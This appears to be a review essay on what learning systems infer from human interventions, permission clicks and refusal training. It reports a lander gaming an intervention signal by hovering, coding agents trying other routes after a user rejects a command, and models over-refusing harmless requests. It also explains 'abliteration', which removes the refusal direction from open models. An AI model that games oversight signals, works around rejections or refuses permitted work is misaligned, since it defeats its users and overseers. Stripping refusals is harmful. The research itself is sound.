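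The main example is a simulated lunar lander, which should touch down on a landing pad. A simulated supervisor intervened only when the lander was descending too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground. Hovering forever is a failure, but the supervisor never intervenes to stop it, so e is zero for this kind of failure.

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, called RIFT, starts from a prior policy that has some grasp of the task but performs it badly. It might come from imitating recorded demonstrations. At each step, the robot's score is

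−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term measures how far the new policy π departs from the prior policy π₀, and ω sets how heavily that departure is penalised. When ω is small, the robot prioritises avoiding interventions and, among the policies that achieve this, chooses one close to the prior. If the prior policy usually heads for the pad, the robot will favour landing over hovering.

The table shows how often landers succeeded with different simulated supervisors. RLIF's results varied widely between training runs.

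| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes promptly | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for intervention | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |

The last two rows are examples of a constant e. If the supervisor misses each moment with the same probability p, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, which weakens the signal but doesn't otherwise change it. False alarms did more harm, because a stop ends the attempt and prevents the system from observing what would have followed. When false alarms were frequent enough that 99 per cent of normal-length attempts would contain at least one, RIFT succeeded only 61 per cent of the time, about the same as RLIF.

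RIFT gets the missing information from the prior policy, not from the silence. The researchers confirmed this by building a prior trained only on interventions. It landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. Similarly, when the supervisor's rule covered only the lander's horizontal behaviour, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground. All the supervisors in these experiments were computer programs, so the results don't show how RIFT would cope with a person whose attention wanders.

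### Modelling the supervisor

A learner can also use a model of how people decide to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that a person compares the action she would take with the one she expects from the robot. The chance that she intervenes is

P(intervention) = Φ(gain − c)

where the gain is how much better her own action would be, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. The supervisor is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because she has more to gain.

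The effort c represents indifference in the model. With a gain of 2 and an effort of 1, the person intervenes 84 per cent of the time, so her silence is good evidence that the robot was doing nothing that bad. If the effort rises to 3, she intervenes only 16 per cent of the time, and her silence is much weaker evidence. MILE trains the robot's policy together with a model of what the person expects the robot to do, and it learns from the periods when she doesn't intervene as well as from her corrections.

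In simulations, MILE matched or beat the other methods on all four tasks. These tests favoured it, because the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula. A test with a real person and a robot arm is more convincing. The arm had to push an octagonal block through a tight hole, and it succeeded 80 per cent of the time after four rounds of three corrected attempts, while the competing methods improved little.

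The researchers also asked ten people to supervise the arm, who intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing "no intervention". But Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, and their model uses only the current moment, so it doesn't account for a supervisor who sees a mistake and waits to see whether the robot recovers.

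### Late interventions

Zhu, Meger and Dudek study that kind of waiting in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). Supervisors may act late because they are distracted, because small errors become visible only as they add up, or because the robot has improved and they have come to trust it. If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before a drifting car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

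Older methods label the few moments before an intervention as bad and the rest as good. If the supervisor intervened late, the original mistake may be labelled good. A longer window would include the mistake, but it would also label many harmless actions as bad.

Zhu and colleagues instead ask supervisors to rate afterwards how late each intervention was, from 1 to 4. A 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the supervisor took over too late to save it. The learner treats these ratings as levels of tolerance. It infers that a stretch of driving that provoked an intervention at tolerance 3 was worse than one that passed without objection at tolerance 3 or lower. Silence from a strict supervisor is therefore stronger evidence of good driving than silence from a lax one.

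On a simulated highway with human supervisors, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs. The rate was 83 to 85 per cent for three alternatives and 100 per cent for a method that assumes prompt intervention. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough preset ones, the new method's rate rose to 58 per cent. The advantage was smaller at a simulated intersection, where 40 per cent of the new method's runs ended early, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for the others. All the methods completed the task about equally often there.

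The highway result took more than 2,200 interventions, and the ratings depend on supervisors judging their own lateness honestly. In a separate test on a simulated walking figure, the researchers kept the amount of data equal and varied only how late the interventions came. A standard imitation method ended its runs early about three times as often when it learned from very late interventions as when it learned from prompt ones.

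### What eight supervisors did

All these methods assume that an intervention reliably indicates a bad action, even if silence does not reliably indicate a good one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. It used a strong reference policy, trained for each task, to estimate how good every action was.

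People intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps. Its actions just before an intervention were about as good as its actions at other times. People were objecting to a stalled attempt, so a learner that attributes the objection to the robot's latest action may be wrong.

The corrections were not reliably better than the actions they replaced. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Of whole interventions, 30.1 per cent moved the robot further from its goal. A person can correctly judge that a robot is stuck and still make a poor next move, particularly with an unfamiliar controller. The comparison also relies on the reference policy's estimates, which may undervalue a different but workable approach.

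These findings break the formula's assumption that nobody objects to acceptable cases. A fuller version adds a second term:

P(objection | x) = e(x) × P(objectionable | x) + f(x) × P(acceptable | x)

where f(x) is the chance that someone objects to an acceptable case. Checking a sample of silent cases is no longer enough to correct the log, because some of the objections need checking too.

One model used stalled progress to predict when people would step in. On new data it anticipated 61 per cent of interventions, compared with 45 per cent for a model based only on how bad the current action is. But fewer than one in five of the interventions the better model predicted happened, so even that model gives only a rough idea of when people will step in.

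Teegavarapu and colleagues then designed a learning method, Q-OIL, that treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. The robot gets a small bonus for the actions people took when they intervened, and the method estimates success at the task separately. Otherwise, the bonus would also reward the mistakes that led people to step in. On real robots, success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than with competing methods. In the hardest test, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in half its attempts and the best competitor in none. Like RIFT, Q-OIL needs information from outside the log, in this case a signal that the task has succeeded.

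### Software agents that ask permission

Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software on a user's computer, produce a different kind of log. The agent asks before it runs a command, and the user clicks to approve or reject it. Every prompt gets an answer, so the log looks like a complete record of the user's decisions. But if users approve without reading, their approvals are little better than silence as evidence of agreement.

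Anthropic's figures suggest that this happens often. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to object to. The approval rates alone can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on both how carefully users read and how good the proposals are. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

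*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found other reasons for approval. It describes people who became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

Some prompts also give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. For instance, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file.

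Anthropic measured attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, so for this kind of command e is low and falls as the session goes on. Anthropic ran the study to support its own automated alternative. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people with more at stake might read more closely.

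Correcting the log is difficult even when e has been measured. Dividing the 3 per cent rejection rate by the measured e of 0.136 would imply that 22 per cent of commands are objectionable. The early-session value of e gives 18 per cent, and the late-session value gives 60 per cent. None of these is a credible estimate of how many commands are dangerous, partly because users also reject harmless commands they don't want.

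Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous, and each approves 970.

| User | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands approved | Dangerous share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, catches 3 of 20 | 17 | 953 | 1.8% |
| Careful, catches 18 of 20 | 2 | 968 | 0.2% |

Both users' logs show 970 approvals and 30 rejections, but these decisions are not equally informative. Before a user approves or rejects it, a command has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. The careful user's approval lowers that chance to about 0.2 per cent, while the hasty user's approval hardly changes it. The careful user's 30 rejections include 18 dangerous commands, and the hasty user's include only 3.

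A model trained to predict these clicks could be right 97 per cent of the time by always predicting approval. It could usefully learn which commands are common and which ones users seldom bother to stop. That may be enough to reduce interruptions for actions that are easy to undo, but it is poor evidence that users would accept a rare and destructive command if they understood it.

The log also omits many decisions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users have used this mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Even a recorded rejection may be weak evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal, so a user who rejects one command might then approve a second that does the same thing.

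Developers are now handing many of these decisions to other models. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that reviews actions in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI says this agent approves around 99 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. These approvals come from the agent, so they are not evidence of what users would accept.

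Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, far more than people did. It did worse in an earlier test, letting through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had already agreed to. For example, when a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

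## Refusal training: what language models learn from refused prompts

Developers who train a language model to refuse choose every example in the record, unlike users who click through a coding agent's prompts. But they still can't be sure what the model will learn from those examples.

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of how it should behave. To teach refusal, they pair harmful prompts with responses such as "Sorry, I can't help with that". They usually mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers so that the model keeps answering ordinary questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5 per cent of the examples, and the model then responded safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts.

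### The training objective

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

L = α × Σ l(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) × Σ l(harmless prompt, answer)

The first sum covers the harmful examples and the second the harmless ones. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. In ordinary fine-tuning, l is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target response. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 50 per cent, l is 0.69, and at 99 per cent it is 0.01. Training therefore makes refusals more likely after the harmful prompts and answers more likely after the harmless ones. When α is 0.2, a given loss on a refusal counts a quarter as much as the same loss on an answer.

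When α is 1, the harmless examples have no effect, so a model that refuses everything does as well as one that refuses only harmful prompts. Including harmless examples rules out refusing everything, but can still leave many possible boundaries between what the model refuses and what it answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a request for the steps to steal documents from a filing cabinet and to answer a request for a poem about autumn. Those two examples don't determine whether the model should refuse a user who has lost the key to a filing cabinet and asks how to open it.

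| Rule the model might learn | Theft prompt | Poem prompt | Lost-key prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refuse questions about filing cabinets | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuse to give practical instructions | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refuse to help with theft | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

The last three rules all fit both training examples. Which one the model ends up closest to depends on what it learned before fine-tuning and on details of the training. A lender faces a similar problem with types of applicant it has never accepted. Unlike the lender, the developer can write the missing example herself if she thinks of it.

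### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically with XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful by hand, and experts checked them. A typical one asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. XSTest also includes harmful prompts, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything.

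Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Cui and colleagues automated the work for OR-Bench in 2024. They had one language model generate prompts from harmful starting material and several others check that the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in 10 categories, including a subset that is difficult even for strong models, and a separate set of harmful prompts. Because language models judged which prompts were harmless, people might disagree with some of those judgments.

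### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues studied what a model learns from the harmless parts of a refused prompt. One of their examples begins, "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" The reason to refuse is the fakery, but the prompt also contains a polite request for help and the ordinary task of making a video. Training makes a refusal more likely after the whole prompt, so the model may associate all of these elements with refusing. The researchers call harmless wording that has this effect a refusal trigger.

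To isolate the triggers, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each refused training prompt, removing the harmful parts and keeping the rest. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. The researchers kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then produced three looser versions of each one. The first changed only the wording, the second could drop one element, such as an object or an action, and the third could drop several.

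The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that someone had already altered to rarely refuse. Almost all refusals after fine-tuning would therefore come from the new training. The table shows the percentage of the harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Harmless test prompts | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
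| Rewritten training prompts | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| One element dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

The model that trained only on refusals refused every rewritten prompt. But it also refused 96 per cent of the loosest versions, so it may have learned to refuse nearly everything, which the objective allows when α is 1. The last column is better evidence for triggers, because the model there had learned to answer some prompts, and its refusals fell from 71 to 45 per cent as the test prompts became less like the ones it had learned to refuse.

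The researchers also looked at the internal activity of an older model, Llama 2, as it processed everyday requests. The activity was more similar to that produced by the triggers when the model refused a request than when it answered one. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a request that resembles a trigger probably also resembles the harmful prompt the trigger came from.

### General and matched harmless examples

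If triggers cause over-refusal, harmless examples should help most when they contain the same triggers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with 248 that they made from the rewritten prompts. The table gives percentages for the altered Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
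|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts it refused* | | | |
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database code (SQL-1K) | 0.80 | 99.10 | 5.40 |
| Borderline requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.00 | 96.00 | 56.00 |
| Borderline requests (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| *Harmful prompts it answered* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
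| JailbreakBench | 80.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

With the general examples, a model that had never refused a mathematics problem refused almost all of them. Using matched examples instead, and only about one-ninetieth as many, nearly eliminated those refusals. The model with matched examples still refused more than half of the borderline requests, and it answered more harmful prompts. On SORRY-Bench, it answered about 1 in 13, compared with about 1 in 70 for the model with general examples.

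Xue and colleagues tested four combinations of model and training method on five sets of harmless prompts. The model with matched examples refused more than it had before refusal training in 16 of those 20 comparisons, and less in only two. These results mostly contradict their claim that their method brought over-refusal below its original level.

The harmless examples had to match the harmful ones closely to keep refusals of everyday requests low. When the researchers replaced the 248 examples with the versions that could drop one element, these refusals rose from 21 to 55 per cent, about as many as with the general examples. With the loosest versions, they reached 60 per cent. Both replacements also roughly halved the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered. Closely matched harmless examples therefore seem to make the model more willing to answer both harmless and harmful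 prompts.

The researchers suggest that words such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous in some settings but are routine in database code. That may explain the refused database requests, but grade-school word problems contain few such words, so the mathematics result is harder to explain. The training method clearly mattered. In one variant, the target response starts by agreeing to help and then refuses, so that the model learns to stop even after it has begun to comply. Llama 2, trained this way with general examples, refused 51 per cent of the mathematics problems.

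Under reinforcement learning, the altered Llama 3 refused none of the mathematics problems, whether its harmless examples were general or matched. The training rewarded the model according to a rule-based check of its own responses and penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty may have protected its mathematics, but the model with general examples still refused 98 per cent of the borderline requests in the hard OR-Bench set. With matched examples, that fell to 57 per cent, but the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 8 to 25 per cent.

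Lu and colleagues' results are another reason not to generalise from the 95.75 per cent figure. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Alpaca, using 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. The resulting model refused 41 per cent of 1,319 OR-Bench prompts. This rate is high but far below Xue and colleagues' 99.85 per cent. The two teams used different refusals and started from different versions of Llama 3, and either difference could have contributed to the gap.

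### Counting refusals by keyword

Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is consistent and easy to apply, but it can misclassify responses. A response that apologises for one limitation and then helps may count as a refusal, while an evasive response without any of the listed phrases counts as an answer. The 0.99 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the model solved the other mathematics problems.

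The same rule measured harmful behaviour, so a response to a harmful prompt counted as a success for the attacker if it lacked a refusal phrase, even if the response was useless. The matched examples may therefore do less harm than it appears. They could also do more harm in practice. In the filing-cabinet example, GPT-4o made the prompt harmless partly by adding the word "legally". If many rewritten prompts contain such reassurances, the model may have learned to comply when it sees them, and people with bad intentions can add them too.

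### How refusal spreads during fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause of over-refusal by tracking models during fine-tuning. They measured the total probability that a model gives to a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This refusal probability can rise well before the model produces any refusals.

The researchers tracked three prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The harmful prompt was "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" A harmless one that sounded similar was about how to eliminate jobs at a company, and an ordinary one was about what happens when a hurricane forms. Ideally, only the harmful prompt would become more likely to be refused. But during the early and middle stages of training, the probability of refusing the hurricane prompt reached about 10 per cent. The model would usually still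 have answered, but a small change in the wording or randomness in how it chose its words could have made it refuse. When they repeated the measurement with 300 general prompts, refusal probability again rose sharply.

Their explanation is that all prompts share the same parameters, so a training step on one prompt changes the response to others. If the model learns to refuse prompt x, then for another prompt x′,

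change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how much the parameter changes that affect the response to x also affect the response to x′. If K is twice as large for the question about jobs as for the question about hurricanes, then a training step on the harmful prompt raises the chance of refusing the jobs question about twice as much.

The researchers estimated K for groups of 25 prompts. K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and it hardly changed during training. Ordinary fine-tuning thus taught the model to refuse both kinds without teaching it to tell them apart. The formula is an approximation, and the researchers applied it only to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of each response, reasoning that the way a response begins largely determines whether the model refuses.

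The same reasoning would explain why matched examples work better than general ones. A training step on an answered prompt should make refusals less likely mainly for prompts that have a high K with it. For example, training on an answered request for a poem about autumn should do little to reduce refusals of a question about filing cabinets.

### The contrastive remedy

Lu and colleagues' solution is to reduce K before the model sees any refusals. They add an earlier stage of contrastive training on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. This stage makes the model's internal activity more similar for two prompts of the same kind and less similar for two of different kinds, and it gives the most weight to the pairs that the model has most trouble separating. The researchers adjust only the layers up to a point near the middle of the model. Ordinary refusal training follows.

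For comparison, they also added the XSTest prompts to ordinary refusal training, each paired with a helpful response. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model answered and the percentage of harmful prompts that it responded to safely. PHTest is another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Model and training | XSTest | OR-Bench | PHTest | Harmful prompts |
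|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66 | 34 | 80 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest prompts added | 74 | 53 | 83 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage | 93 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 79 | 59 | 85 | 93 |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest prompts added | 84 | 59 | 85 | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B, contrastive stage | 93 | 85 | 90 | 91 |

The XSTest column overstates how well the method works, because the model had already trained on those prompts. OR-Bench and PHTest are fairer tests, and the improvement on OR-Bench is large, with little or no loss of safety. The middle rows use the same XSTest prompts, so the extra gain must come from how the contrastive stage uses them.

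The 250 harmless XSTest prompts added in ordinary training had much less effect than Xue and colleagues' 248, probably because the XSTest prompts were not derived from the particular prompts that these models learned to refuse and made up only about 1 per cent of the training data.

The contrastive stage had side effects. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred the contrastive versions of the two larger models over the ordinary versions in only about 46 per cent of comparisons, and Llama 3's score on a difficult science test fell from 56 to 51 per cent. The theory also has a gap, because Lu and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that their method lowers an upper limit on K, which doesn't guarantee that K itself falls. They did measure a substantial fall in K between the two kinds of prompt, at least for the 50 XSTest prompts they checked.

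### Refusal inside the model

A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a consistent difference between two groups of prompts is a direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) revises that finding.

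To find the direction, a researcher records the model's internal numbers for 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Call the result r, scaled to length 1. The researcher can then change the numbers x as the model runs:

to add refusal: x + s × r

to remove it: x − (x · r) × r

Here s is the strength of the push, and x · r is how far x already points along r. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Others soon used the technique, which they called "abliteration", to remove refusals from publicly available models.

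Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, and others concerned tasks the model can't perform, questions too incomplete to answer, or harmless prompts that sound harmful. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. If refusal were a single direction, the similarities would be close to 1.

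Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The researchers tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the model originally refused half of each. With a strong push in any of the directions, Google's Gemma 2 refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. It still classified only about half of the prompts correctly, as a model that refused everything would. As the researchers strengthened the push, the two refusal rates rose together.

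Adding a direction, like changing a lender's threshold, therefore makes the model refuse more readily without making it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced refusals on the grounds that the model isn't human, others on the grounds that it didn't understand, and others on grounds of safety or the law.

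Removing the direction for one kind of refusal usually eliminated fewer than half of the refusals on a pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of them, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core. They found further support with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. A small set of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared only with particular topics or styles.

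Over-refusal seems to be more closely tied to proper refusal in some models than in others. Removing the direction that Joad and colleagues derived from XSTest eliminated 73.5 per cent of an older Qwen model's refusals of harmful prompts, but only 4 per cent of Gemma's. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and caution that larger ones may work differently. They also cite a 2024 finding that models refuse some requests even before this kind of fine-tuning, which suggests that refusal training partly strengthens an existing tendency.

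### Over-refusal in commercial models

The companies that sell the largest models publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Anthropic tests over-refusal with prompts that a model should answer even though they concern sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tests each model with and without the written instructions that the model receives in the Claude.ai app. The table gives percentages from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September.

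| Model | Harmless refused, alone | Harmless refused, in app | Harmful handled safely, alone | Harmful handled safely, in app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 96.67 | 99.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 96.34 | 98.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 96.94 | 99.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 94.67 | 99.53 |

The trade-off between the two kinds of mistake remains, but it is much smaller. The app's instructions made all four models handle harmful prompts more safely and refuse slightly more harmless ones. Fable 5.1 improved by almost 5 percentage points on harmful prompts and got worse by a third of a point on harmless ones.

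A low average refusal rate can hide topics on which a model refuses too many harmless prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model refused slightly more harmless prompts than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, which refused 0.40 per cent on its own. Most of the increase came from prompts about explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulations.

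The difference was larger when the models worked as coding agents. Anthropic gave them 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on computer security, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, and ran each request ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92 per cent of the malicious requests, up from 77 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, but it helped with only 92 per cent of the permitted ones, down from 97 per cent. A more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, refused 90 per cent of the malicious requests and helped with 99.6 per cent of the permitted ones, so a model can distinguish the two kinds of request better than Sonnet 5 did.

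OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings, and that it handles harmful requests more safely (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI charts these results and describes them in relative terms, so they are difficult to compare with Anthropic's percentages.

These rates are far below those in the fine-tuning experiments, where even the altered Llama 3 with matched examples refused 21 per cent of everyday requests. Part of the gap comes from the tests, since OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that models struggle with, while Anthropic chose its own prompts and graded the responses itself. The models also differ. The experiments briefly trained small models on refusals, whereas commercial models are much more capable and are trained far more extensively, so the experiments are better evidence of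 how refusal can spread than of how often a commercial model refuses.

Users may also see more refusals than the table suggests, because Anthropic tested the models without the separate filters that screen requests in its released products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 before its launch, the system passed roughly 8 per cent of the tasks to another model.

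## Recorded reasons: how explained refusals differ from bare ones as training data

A response such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" shows a model the decision but not the reason for it. Lawyers reading old cases distinguish the ruling, which settles who won, from the *ratio decidendi*, the reason the ruling depended on. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, later courts look for that reason when they treat a case as a precedent, a past decision that counts in favour of deciding a similar case the same way.

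Suppose a platform removes a post that offers a hunting knife for sale to anyone who can collect it that evening. The moderator might have objected because the seller didn't ask for proof of age, because the platform bans the sale of weapons, or because it bans all private sales. Later, one post offers the same knife only to adults with identification, and another offers a used bicycle to anyone. If the problem was proof of age, both posts can stay. If it was weapons, only the knife post should be removed, and if it was private sales, both should be. The entry "removed" is consistent with all three reasons, and so would be a thousand more removed listings for knives without an age check. Adding the one-word note "weapon" would identify the moderator's reason.

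Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that the hard part of following precedent is deciding which features make two cases relevantly similar. A recorded reason names those features, but in the Reddit logs described earlier, only about 594,000 of 3.7 million comments came with a reason.

### Stock statements and rationales

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what reasons add to refusal training. Most refusals in the public collection they used have two parts: a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to edit 256 of these refusals into versions with one part or both, leaving the prompts unchanged. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, then used each mixture to fine-tune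 four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of which had been fine-tuned before.

A model can refuse a request by giving a reason, without any stock refusal statement. When asked how to blow up a house, one model trained only on rationales responded that this was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. The same model explained how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on both rationales and stock refusal statements refused to explain it.

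The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered. Another language model classified the responses and counted evasive or partial answers as refusals.

| Content of the training refusals | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Statement only | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 |
| Rationale, then statement | 60 | 60 | 54 | 61 |
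| Rationale only | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 |
| Rationale only, in generic terms | 66 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
| Rationale only, naming the request | 80 | 83 | 72 | 72 |

Removing the refusal statement made a large difference, but adding a rationale after it did not help. Three of the four models answered fewer harmless prompts when a rationale followed the statement than when it stood alone. On OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts, the two versions performed about equally. A developer who only added explanations to stock refusals might therefore gain nothing.

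The last two rows compare generic and specific rationales. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, the specific rationale began by explaining that counterfeiting is illegal, while the generic one referred only to "this kind of behavior". Using specific rationales instead of generic ones raised Llama 3.1's score by 14 percentage points.

Training on rationales alone may slightly weaken refusals of harmful prompts. In one test, MaliciousInstruct, Llama 3.1 complied with 2 per cent of the harmful prompts after training on both the refusal and the rationale, and with 6 per cent after training on rationales alone. In another, AdvBench, the rate was 2 per cent either way. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, the two versions never differed by more than 3 points, and neither was consistently safer. The evidence of a rise is stronger for rationales that name the request. After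 training on these, Mistral complied with 6 per cent of AdvBench prompts, compared with 1 per cent after training on both parts. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures were 5 per cent and zero.

### The effect of a fixed opening

Kim and Kim argue that stock refusals teach a model to react to surface wording. The same sentence follows many prompts that contain words like "kill" or "steal", so the model learns to associate those words with it. This is similar to the last section's account of refusal triggers. A rationale varies with the request, so a model can't predict it as easily from one alarming word.

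To test this, the researchers blanked out one word of a prompt at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. They examined 79 harmless XSTest prompts by hand. For the model trained on rationales, the influential words reflected what the user was asking in 78 of them. For the model trained on both parts, they did so in only 7, and in 48 the influence came from a risky-sounding word.

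The statement's repetition may matter more than its meaning. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama 3.1 answered only 44 per cent of the harmless prompts, almost as few as with the stock refusal. With 15 different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55 per cent. Even a polite phrase can apparently become a signal to refuse if it regularly precedes refusals. The gain from moving the statement to the end also fits Lu and colleagues' reasoning that a response's opening largely determines whether the model refuses.

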